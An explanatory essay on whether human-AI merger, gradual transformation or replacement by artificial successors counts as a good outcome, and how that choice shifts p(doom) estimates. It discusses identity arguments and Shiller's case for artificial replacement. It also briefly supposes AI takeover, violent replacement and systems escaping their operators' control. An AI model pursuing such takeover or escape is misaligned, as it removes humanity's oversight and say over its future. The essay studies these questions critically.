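# Human-AI merger and gradual human transformation: whether they count as good outcomes, and what that does to estimates of doom

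## What merger, gradual transformation and "doom" mean

Human-AI merger means joining a human and a machine into one thinking system. This could happen through brain implants, replacement of brain parts, or uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer by copying the brain's working structure. Gradual transformation is a broader idea, in which human bodies, minds or institutions change in many small steps until the resulting being or society is unlike today's. Both ideas matter to the debate over AI risk because anyone who estimates the chance that AI ends in disaster has to decide whether a future without ordinary humans in charge is a disaster. Many people who publish estimates don't say how they decided.

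In one such future, most people in 2150 live as uploads or have brains and bodies that are largely machine. A minority have stayed as people are now. They are safe and comfortable, but none holds power or is likely to, because important decisions are made too fast for an unaided brain to follow. The change took about a century, without war or killing, and most of the steps looked at the time like medical treatments or conveniences.

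Two careful readers could agree on every event between now and 2150 and still disagree about whether this outcome is a success or doom. One could call it a success because most diseases are gone and the uploads remember their childhoods and care about their friends. Children have always grown into people their great-grandparents would have found strange, and this reader sees 2150 as more of the same. The other reader calls it doom. She doubts that the uploads are the same people as the originals, and she isn't sure that they feel anything. The only beings she is confident are human have permanently lost their say in what happens.

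### From implants to replacement

It helps to lay the possible futures out by how far each one departs from the present:

1. Implants. A device in or near the brain picks up signals from it, or sends signals in, and a computer acts on them. The brain still does the thinking.
2. Replacement of brain parts. Artificial components take over the work of damaged tissue, and later perhaps of healthy tissue. If this goes on long enough, no biological brain is left.
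3. Uploading. A computer runs a copy of the brain's working structure. The original brain may or may not survive the copying.
4. Change over generations. Parents edit their children's genes, add devices, or leave more and more of life to machines. No individual crosses a line, but the distant descendants would no longer count as the same species.
5. Peaceful handover to artificial minds. Humans build machines that think, let them run things, and then retire or dwindle. The new minds are not copies of anybody.
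6. Violent replacement. Artificial minds take control against the will of humans and kill them or starve them out.

The scenarios could happen in a different order from the one listed here. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, but companies already sell AI systems that do office work, so a handover could well come before an upload. The scenarios could also happen together, with some people merging, others handing over their affairs, and a few refusing both.

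The scenarios from replacement of brain parts onwards can each end with a successor in charge, meaning a non-human or heavily altered mind that takes humanity's place as the main inhabitant or decision-maker of the future. Hardly anybody would call a paralysed man's implant doom or a massacre a success. People disagree about the four scenarios in between, and some writers hold that replacement by artificial minds would be good or at least acceptable, a view known as successionism.

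### Who wants a merger, and how far the technology has got

The best-known case for merger as a goal comes from the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a short blog post of 2017, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His argument starts from conflict. If two species both want to be the dominant one and only one can be, they will fight, so it would be better to have a single team whose members care about each other. He thought that superhuman AI would arrive in any case unless humanity destroyed itself first. The alternative to a successful merge, on his guess, was for humans to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade out. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.)

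The weak step in that argument is the one from merging to being on one team. Humans belong to one species and still fight over dominance, and merged humans might compete with each other, with people who declined to merge, and with AI systems that had no human part. Altman also used "merge" very broadly. He believed the merge had already begun, with phones, social media feeds and search engines steering what people do and think, and he allowed that it might consist of everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. Such a friendship is closer to gradual transformation, and possibly to handover, depending on who ends up making the decisions. It isn't a merger in the sense of one thinking system.

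TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later post in which Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026, however, he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted that line with the 2017 essay and interpreted it as an attempt to calm the public. The two statements are consistent if merging counts as a way of elevating people, but the second reader of the 2150 story would deny that it does.

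Others have arrived at the same goal for different reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a fusion of human and machine intelligence for decades, most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and subtitled its 2024 sequel *When We Merge with AI*. He presents the fusion mainly as a way to expand what humans can be. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to become one, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the company's first patient. Hyperdimensional's essay *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more defensive argument, suggesting that humans will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of man and machine. Merger is then a means of avoiding disempowerment, so it is odd to count it as a form of disempowerment, though it could still turn out to be one.

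Current technology is at the very start of the list of scenarios. A brain-computer interface is a device that lets a brain exchange signals with a computer. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the activity that goes with an intended movement, and software turns it into commands that move a cursor. Vance is being generous when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused right into his brain. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the system gives people with severe physical limitations another way to operate digital equipment. It doesn't cure paralysis or restore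 natural speech, and nothing in her account suggests that the implant takes over any of the patient's thinking.

The number of people with implants is also small. Neuralink had 21 trial participants at the end of January 2026 and said its device had caused no serious adverse events, according to Santhosh (2026) in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*. Seven patients had received the implant at a London hospital in the last three months of 2025. Musk had announced "high-volume production" for 2026 (Reuters, *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says*, 2026). By late November the company put its total at more than 30, about ten more than in January. That month it also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had permitted a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results a company can use to seek approval for sale,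 in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. Silverman notes that the announcement didn't give the number of participants or a completion date, and that the implant remains investigational. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people have received an implanted interface in clinical trials across all companies.

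Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The founders want to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue. Some of them had worked on ultrasound at a non-profit organisation, where their team detected brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. That is still far from a shared mind, as the company appears to recognise. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes it as saying that it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Infobae adds that Merge Labs hasn't said publicly which medical or commercial uses it has in mind.

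Work toward merger has funding but has produced very little so far. Replacing healthy brain parts and uploading remain hypothetical, so arguments about whether they would be good have to rely more on thought experiments than on evidence from patients.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

People who discuss bad outcomes from AI often use terms with different meanings interchangeably. Extinction means that no biological humans remain, whatever else does. Disempowerment means that humans exist but have permanently lost control over their collective future. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the long-term future's potential value, with or without extinction.

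Counting biological humans is enough to tell whether extinction has occurred. It hasn't in the world of 2150, because a minority of them remains. If that minority died of old age without leaving children, the same world would become a case of extinction, even if nothing had happened to the uploads. Disempowerment is harder to apply because it depends on whether uploads are humans. If they are, humans run everything in 2150, and if they aren't, humans have lost control completely. Calling the 2150 world an existential catastrophe, or denying that it is one, requires a view about what is valuable.

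The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* introduced the concept of existential risk, defining it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. That phrase is deliberately broader than "the human species". It covers uploads, heavily modified descendants of humans, and perhaps AIs that were not copied from a brain. One of the catastrophes the paper lists is a future in which human life continues but humankind can never become posthuman, meaning beings with capacities well beyond those of present people. By that standard, a permanent ban on merger might be a catastrophe, and the 2150 world might be a way of avoiding it.

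Suppose an AI kills every human and then spreads across the galaxy, working on some project of its own. If the AI counts as intelligent life, then Earth-originating intelligent life has literally survived. The event is still a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition if it ruins the potential of that life, and his 2013 restatement, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specifies a potential for "desirable" future development. That word lets him condemn the murderous AI and welcome the benign upload, but only with an account of what is desirable, which the definition doesn't supply.

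In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explains in a note that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents (beings that can respond to moral reasons), "humanity" should include them, which makes his standard closer to Bostrom's than it sounds. He puts humanity at the centre because humans are the only moral agents anyone knows of, and he says outright that he doesn't mean to imply that successors to *Homo sapiens* wouldn't matter.

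An upload that thinks as its original did would pass Ord's test. An AI that can follow a moral argument but is not moved by it is a less clear case, since philosophers disagree about whether even humans like this are moral agents. Ord also does not approve of every peaceful replacement. He thinks civilisation could get stuck in a bad state that people chose, for example if humanity deliberately replaced itself with something much less valuable than it realised, such as machines that can't feel. For Ord, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody were killed and everyone voted for it.

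Bostrom and Ord therefore agree that the end of *Homo sapiens* and the end of what matters can come apart. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, supplies a vocabulary for the ways in which they do. In *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*, Torres separates several things that people mean by the phrase:

- Demographic extinction: the human population falls to zero.
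- Phyletic extinction: the species evolves into another one. The line of descent continues, as it did when earlier human species gave rise to later ones.
- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for ever.
- Final extinction: the species disappears for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humanity or its descendants persist but lose something essential to being human.
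- Premature extinction: humanity ends before it has reached some goal, such as fulfilling its potential.

The most important distinction here is between phyletic extinction, in which a species evolves into another, and final extinction, in which it ends without successors. Change over generations could cause phyletic extinction, and so could a merger that everybody joined. The species would be gone, though perhaps no generation would have seen anything end. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be final extinction. Someone who cares only about avoiding final extinction can be calm about phyletic extinction, but someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* can't.

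However, the distinction doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. Violent replacement by AI is terminal extinction, but if machines count as successors it isn't final extinction, which puts it in the same category as universal uploading. To tell the two apart, we have to ask what the successors are like and how they came to be the only ones left. Normative extinction concerns the first question, since it covers descendants who survive in great numbers but lack whatever made human life worth continuing. With Torres's terms, we can say which loss somebody fears, but not how bad that loss would be.

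### What p(doom) measures

People discussing AI usually reduce all of this to a single number, p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophic outcome. The term began as half-joking shorthand in online discussions of AI risk and reached the newspapers in 2023. "Doom" has no standard definition. Some people mean that every human dies. Others include any permanent loss of control to machines, even if people live on in comfort, and still others mean existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Estimates also differ in the period they cover (the next decade, this century, ever) and in whether they assume that someone builds very powerful AI.

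The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano ran into this problem often enough that in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023) he stopped giving one number. He instead gave separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most humans, and for humanity irreversibly messing up its future soon after building powerful AI. The last was by far the largest. Separate estimates are an improvement, but "messing up" is a value judgement, and two people could accept Christiano's whole picture of events and still disagree about whether the 2150 world counts as a messed-up future.

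The simplest way to see what is going on is to write the number out. Let each possible future have a probability, and let the classification rule be the rule by which an estimate decides which outcomes count as doom. Then

p(doom) = the sum of the probabilities of all the futures that the rule counts as doom.

Suppose the two readers of the 2150 story both give that future a 30% chance, give violent replacement 10%, and expect things to go well in the remaining 60%. The reader who counts the 2150 future as a success has a p(doom) of 10%, while the other has a p(doom) of 40%. An outsider who saw only those two numbers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second reader thinks AI systems are harder to control or governments are less competent.

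Evidence about how likely each outcome is comes from engineering, economics and politics. A failed implant trial should lower the odds of merger by implant, and a run of AI systems that escape their operators' control should raise the odds of violent replacement. Neither result would show whether a world of uploads would be good. That depends on whether people survive being uploaded, what a mind that was never human is worth, whether humanity has a claim of its own, and whether it matters how the change came about. The second reader could cut her p(doom) from 40% to 10% without revising any of her forecasts if someone persuaded her that a person can survive being uploaded and that the minority's loss of power was justified.

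## Whether a person survives gradual replacement by machine parts

The reader who counted the 2150 world as doom doubted that the uploads were the same people as the originals. If people survive merger, a fully merged world could come about without a single death, but if they don't, everyone who merged has died, peacefully and unnoticed. In a world of ten billion people where nine out of ten merged, that would be nine billion deaths.

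Even if gradual replacement killed nine billion people, the outcome might not be bad overall, because most of them would have died of something else eventually and the minds that replaced them might lead good lives. The deaths would still be a great loss, and anyone deciding whether to merge would want to know whether she would survive.

The case that a person survives merging with a machine is considerably stronger if their brain is replaced bit by bit than if it is scanned and run as a copy. Gradual replacement also fits a merger that happens in small steps over a century.

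### One per cent of a brain each month

The best-known argument for survival comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and he published the part on uploading again as *Mind Uploading* (2014). He imagines a man called Dave. Each month a silicon circuit takes over from 1% of Dave's brain, and it does exactly what the old tissue did, so that the same signals coming in produce the same signals going out. One imagined method uses tiny robots, each of which attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. After 100 months Dave has no biological brain left. The argument then runs:

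1. After each monthly operation, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So the man with the silicon brain at month 100 is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first step must hold that one of the hundred operations kills the patient. Chalmers answers that each operation could replace just one neuron. Replacing one neuron would then have to be fatal, yet people lose neurons all the time and survive.

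This reasoning has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repeating the step we could "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers recognizes that a critic could object that small changes add up for Dave too. Survival may come in degrees, so that Dave survives almost completely from one month to the next but hardly at all over a hundred months. Chalmers finds this difficult to believe because brains naturally replace their own matter over the years, so if slow replacement gradually kills people, ordinary life does too.

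His answer works against someone who objects to any new matter, but less well against someone who objects specifically to silicon. The body replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, and a critic can accept that this is harmless while denying that a chip is an equally good substitute. She needs to know whether the chip does everything that matters, and above all whether Dave would still feel anything.

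### Whether experience would fade on the way

Chalmers addressed this in an earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache feels. As chips replace Dave's neurons, his qualia could vanish in a single operation, fade over many, or stay the same.

Experience seems very unlikely to disappear suddenly during gradual replacement. If a single operation ended it, we could divide that operation into ten smaller ones, and experience would either fade across the ten or end with one of them. If it ended with one, we could divide that one again, and keep going until a rich conscious life depended on a single neuron.

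Fading seems odd for a different reason. Suppose Dave looks at an apple halfway through the replacement. If his experience has faded, he may see the apple in shades of grey, but because his brain works just as before, he describes it as bright red and believes what he says. He would be conscious and reasoning normally, yet badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the experience stays. He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other, whatever they are made of. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

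The best reply is that Dave's reports are very weak evidence of what he experiences, because the thought experiment guarantees that he will say the same things at every stage, whatever he feels. Someone who doubts that a silicon brain is conscious already distrusts what Dave says when his brain is all silicon, and needs a reason to trust him more when it is half silicon. People can also be wrong about their own experience on a large scale, as some blind patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But their brains are working abnormally and Dave's isn't, so Chalmers's conclusion is still the more natural one, though it could be wrong.

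Chalmers's argument also leaves open whether anyone could build the chips it assumes. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires.

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) suggest testing patients who receive chips in parts of the brain that support consciousness. Researchers could watch for signs that some kind of experience has gone missing, including what the patients report. This test could reveal a faulty chip, but it couldn't settle whether a perfect one preserves experience, because a chip that copies all of a neuron's effects would produce the same reports with or without experience.

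For the same reason, a contented population of merged people would prove little. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He is probably right, but people would stop worrying even if those friends and relatives felt nothing.

### Parfit on whether identity matters

If Dave does stay conscious, we can still ask whether the person at month 100 is Dave. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on personal identity, thought that questions like this may have no answer, and that we don't need one.

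His combined spectrum is a range of alternative operations on one man, who would undergo only one of them. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing. A little further along, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty, and he wakes up very slightly more like her in body and mind. In the middle, the patient who wakes has about half of the man's memories and features and half of Garbo's. At the far end, the surgeons destroy him and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

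Nearly everyone agrees that the man survives at the near end and doesn't at the far end. So either there is a sharp line somewhere between, where a few cells determine whether he survives, or in some cases there is no fact about whether he does. Parfit accepted the second option. On his view, once we knew exactly how many of the man's cells, memories and habits remained in those cases, there would be nothing left to find out. Asking whether the result was still him would be like asking whether a club that closed and reopened with half its members is the same club.

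He argued separately that identity isn't what we should care about. Suppose that surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. He can't be identical with both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one. Yet if only one of the transplants had worked, most of us would say that he had survived. Parfit thought that a double success could hardly be as bad as death. What matters, on his view, is a relation that the man has to both patients, which he called relation R. It has two parts:

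- Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an old belief. It comes in degrees.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being five.

Parfit thought that any cause could preserve relation R, the psychological connectedness and continuity that he believed matters in survival. On his view, Dave's silicon brain would preserve this relation as well as his original brain would, and even a scanned copy would be about as good as ordinary survival.

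One reply to the combined spectrum is to accept that there is a sharp line between surviving and not surviving. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), points out that some philosophers already treat vagueness this way. They hold that sand becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know the number. Similarly, replacing one particular cell might end the person, though nobody could know which cell. This view is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone should dread crossing the line so much when only one cell separates the two sides.

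A more serious objection to relation R concerns motive. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who expect to become posthuman usually defend the possibility by treating a person as a pattern, but that anyone who accepts this revised idea of identity must still explain why we should want to survive in that form. A woman who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up wants to be there herself, and it may not comfort her to hear that somebody with her memories will be there. Parfit would answer that being there herself never involved anything more than this.

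Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, doubts that uploading could move anyone to a computer, but asks whether it might serve a person's interests just as well as if it did.

Philosophers disagree on these questions. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% leaned toward a psychological view of identity and 17% toward a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned toward saying the traveller survives and 31% toward saying the traveller dies.

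### The biological view

*Are We Animals?* (Whaley 2021) describes a case on which psychological theories and their main rival disagree. Doctors move your brain from a dying body into another one and keep the old body alive for a while to donate its healthy organs. Psychological theories imply that you wake up in the new body. The biological view, or animalism, holds that you are a human animal, so you remain on the first operating table without a brain.

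In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson applies this view to uploading. He argues that people are material things, and that nobody can move a material thing by sending information about it. Whether or not the scan kills the animal, the animal stays where it was. He adds that the same scan could be loaded into two computers. The two resulting people would have an equal claim to be the original, but they couldn't both be that person.

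Gradual replacement is a much harder case for Olson. He accepts that a material thing can change all its parts over time, as living bodies do, and rules out only a complete change at once. He also admits that the problem of doubles is difficult to raise when the change is gradual. But he doubts that anybody would call gradual uploading possible and sudden uploading impossible, because the difference would need an explanation.

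Weber argues that an ordinary object lasts because its earlier states cause its later ones, and that new parts join in this process only after working alongside the old ones for a while. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, 97 of the parts are established if one part changes per unit, 85 if five change, and 70 if ten change. If all the parts change at once, none are established. With a month as the unit, Dave's timetable matches the slowest of these rates. He has one continuing brain that slowly turns to silicon, whereas a scan destroys one brain and starts another.

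Chalmers is tempted to go further, and asks why Dave, if he survives replacement over years, wouldn't also survive it over hours, or seconds, or in an instant. Weber uses the same point to block this step, answering that at some speed too little of the old brain is left to carry the new parts along. He can't say what that speed is, and he accepts that there may be a range of borderline cases.

Weber also notes that on the standard biological view an organism can outlive its original brain, so Dave could survive as an animal with silicon in its skull. But on this view Dave dies when the rest of his body does, even if his mind is by then running in a data centre. An animalist could therefore accept that people can survive having parts replaced and still believe that the founders of a world of uploads are all dead.

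### Schneider's warning about merger

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who shares many aims with advocates of radical enhancement, thinks that merging with AI might kill them. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she discusses Jake Sullivan, a character in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has a brain condition that could kill him at any time, so he pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner still ill, while the android starts a new life with his memories. Both feel continuous with the man who went in, but they aren't the same person, so having Jake's mental pattern can't be enough to be Jake. Schneider suggests that being the same person also requires following an unbroken path through space and time, which the android doesn't do.

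Dave meets that condition. There is never a second Dave, and he never jumps from one place to another, so the case of Jake Sullivan gives him no reason to refuse. Schneider has other reasons for caution that do apply to him. If a person is essentially her biological brain, replacing it ends her, even if the replacement is gradual. Chips might also fail to support consciousness, and too many changes might produce a different person.

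Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Theories of identity conflict on whether the customer would survive, so Turner and Schneider recommend what they call "metaphysical humility". They would require sellers to tell customers about this conflict, much as some hospitals require counselling before a genetic test, and they advise people for now to prefer biological enhancements to ones that replace brain tissue.

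That is sensible advice for the healthy, but some people have much less to lose. If there were an even chance of surviving Merge, a woman of thirty would be risking fifty good years, while a patient with a month to live would be risking only that month and could gain decades.

### When the traits change as well

So far, the replacements have changed Dave's material but not his mind. Most people who want to merge with machines want to become cleverer, happier or longer-lived, and that changes the mind. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds a memory chip, years later a chip that connects her to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. Schneider asks at what point the person would no longer be herself.

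To keep the two kinds of change apart, take a second patient, Anna. She has no chips at all. Drugs and gene therapy improve her own living brain, and each month she keeps 99% of the traits she had the month before, counting memories, beliefs, tastes and aims as traits of equal weight. If the losses fall at random and nothing lost comes back, the share of her original traits left after *n* months is 0.99^*n*:

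- after 60 months, the length of the Merge package, about 55%;
- after 69 months, half;
- after 100 months, about 37%.

Anna changes almost not at all from one month to the next, but by the end she has lost nearly two-thirds of what she started with. By month 100, Dave has none of his original brain tissue but still has all of his traits. The theories differ very widely on which of the two patients survives. The table includes the narrative view, which holds that a person survives as long as she can connect her life into one story. The table also assumes that Dave's chips preserve consciousness.

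| View | Dave: new material, same traits | Anna: same brain, 37% of traits |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives, because each month overlaps heavily with the next |
| Parfit's relation R | Keeps everything that matters | Keeps continuity, but has lost much of the direct connection |
| Biological view | Survives while his body lives | Survives |
| Person as biological brain | Dies, suddenly or by degrees | Survives |
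| Narrative view | Survives | Survives if the changes still make sense to her as part of her life |

If Anna keeps changing at the same rate for 38 years, she retains only about 1% of her original traits, even though continuity from each month to the next is never broken. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives this kind of change as long as each stage is continuous enough with the one before. Someone who cares about direct connection to the original person will see much less to look forward to in Anna's distant future.

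The speed of change may matter less than it seems. A person who kept 99.9% of her traits each month would also have only 37% of them left after about 84 years. Nobody has measured the real rate, but if people ordinarily change at anywhere near this rate, a long life changes a person as much as Anna's treatment changed her in eight years, yet we don't usually say that people who reach old age died along the way.

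### Changes a person could welcome

Surviving a change doesn't make it good for the person. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) asks when becoming posthuman would be good for the person, leaving aside the costs, the medical risks and the effects on society. He considers the capacities of healthy lifespan, intellect and emotion.

He starts with a case where the answer may be no. Joe Bloggs might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to turn into Haydn. He would have to lose his memories, aims and personality on the way, and there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy the improvement. Becoming posthuman needn't be like that, because a person could keep all these things and add to them. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that she remains herself is strongest if:

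- the change adds or strengthens abilities without taking old ones away;
- it happens gradually over a long time;
- she chooses each step freely and competently;
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story of her life as she understands it.

Dave could meet all of these conditions. Anna meets some, but with 37% of her traits left, it is doubtful whether she meets the ones about memories and desires. Bostrom doesn't require every condition, and warns against holding technological changes to a stricter standard than changes brought by migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

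He mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult remembers almost nothing of being a baby and has very different abilities and feelings. If that much change destroys identity, growing up destroys it too, and we don't consider growing up a misfortune. If it doesn't, becoming posthuman needn't destroy identity either. He uses the same comparison against the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who argued that a 200-year life would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't keep someone the same person for that long.

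The comparison with a baby is persuasive about survival but less so about what is good for an adult, because a baby has no marriage, faith or life's work to give up. Bostrom recognises part of this difference when he returns to Mr Bloggs, who is deeply committed to a wife who very much wants him not to become posthuman. Bloggs might survive the change and become healthier and cleverer, but it could still be bad for him because it would break the commitment he cares about most. Bostrom regards this as a special case, since people with greater abilities could keep most of their commitments, and keep some of them better.

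Free choice is an odd item on a list about identity, since a refugee forced to leave home is still the same person afterwards. It matters more to whether a change is good for the person. A clerk who accepts a memory chip because nobody will employ her without one may keep her friends, her past and her character. She would then have survived on nearly every theory of identity, but she could still reasonably complain that she never wanted the chip.

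## The case for counting non-human successors as a good outcome

If nobody survives merging with a machine, every upload in the 2150 world is a new person with somebody else's memories. The reader who called that world a success could still defend it. The uploads have friends, interests and long healthy lives, and she might think such lives make a future good, whoever lives them. The same defence would cover artificial minds that aren't copies of anyone.

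She is taking an impartial view, on which value depends on features such as consciousness and welfare, not on who has them. Her argument goes:

1. A future is good to the extent that it contains conscious beings whose lives go well.
2. A being's species and material make no difference to the value of its life.
3. Artificial or heavily altered minds could be conscious and live well. They might live better than humans do, and there might be more of them.
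4. So a future in which such minds have taken humanity's place could be as good as a human future, or better.

The best-known impartial view is total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the total welfare in them. Total utilitarians usually think extinction is terrible because so many good lives would never happen. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although it would kill nobody. If missing lives are what makes extinction so bad, successors who live equally good lives in equal numbers would make up for most of the loss. Unlike an asteroid strike, an AI takeover might leave a civilisation of such successors.

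On this view, an AI that killed eight billion people would do enormous harm, but if ten million billion good lives followed, the dead would amount to less than a millionth of the lives at stake. Someone could reasonably see that as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. The argument also supports only the claim that a future of successors could be good, and most of the successors people might actually build could still be worthless.

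### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can build beings with much better lives. Shiller assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes we could leave out the worst human traits, such as cruelty, decaying bodies and insatiable desires. He thinks there is a lot of room for improvement because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy.

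His main moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. It holds that we should make later generations' lives much better whenever we can without giving up much ourselves, even if that changes who gets born.

Shiller defends this by starting from the harder-to-deny claim that we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves. A generation might get slightly richer by heating the planet. Its policy would also affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who later live in the heat couldn't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Most of us think the policy would be wrong anyway. Shiller infers that the wrong lies in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one, and that we would make the same choice by refusing an improvement that required little sacrifice.

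A critic could reply that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller doubts that this distinction matters much here, because when our choice determines who will exist, there is no fixed group of future people to harm or fail to help.

The rest of his argument is that the land, energy and effort that support human lives could support artificial lives that are better and need fewer resources, so at some point we should make our children artificial. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, not that humanity has a strict duty to do it or that anyone should stop people having children.

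Shiller considers three objections:

- Imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever obstacles make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later.
- We could improve humans instead. He replies that it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't built for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.
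- Humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that we could keep a small number of humans anyway.

Shiller's reply about imperfections is convincing, but his reply about improving humans is a guess about which technology will work first. In his reply about diversity, he concedes more than he seems to notice, because if keeping a small human population requires almost no sacrifice, we can get nearly all the benefits of successors without going extinct.

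Bostrom proposed a much larger compromise, in which humans would keep one galaxy and a hundred billion others would be used to produce as much pleasure as possible. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses it as a response to the dilemma of whether to do what is best for humanity or for the universe. Someone who strictly wants to maximise pleasure would want the last galaxy too, but anyone with even slight doubts about that goal has a good reason to leave it to us. The impartial argument therefore supports creating successors much more strongly than it supports getting rid of humans.

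Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) replies to Shiller that humans have been making themselves more artificial, and living better as a result, since they invented language and writing. That is true, but those inventions didn't end the human line, which is what Shiller proposes to do. The reply works better as support for the second objection, because it gives an example of humans improving their lives without being replaced.

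Shiller suggests that sceptics of his argument might hold that artificial minds are impossible, that we could never know we had made one, that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe future generations very little. He finds doubt about whether we could know "very reasonable", but points out that it leaves the moral question open. If better science removed that doubt, the sceptic would have to face Shiller's conclusion again.

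Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose something more modest. They want humanity to survive, but would prepare digital successors as insurance against a catastrophe such as a runaway pandemic. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He adds that the insurance might fail if AI caused the extinction, since a rogue AI would probably want the successors' computers for itself. A friendly AI that could protect the successors from it could presumably protect humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that their approach is compatible with trying to prevent extinction. Their successors also have to meet a lower standard than Shiller's, because they only need to be better than an empty world.

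### Machines as children

Many people who welcome successors think of them as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the image in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that one chapter describes humans replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. Moravec also applied the image to machines that people build from scratch, which he called "ourselves in more potent form". If he is right, leaving the future to machines is like leaving an inheritance to one's children, which parents usually hope to do.

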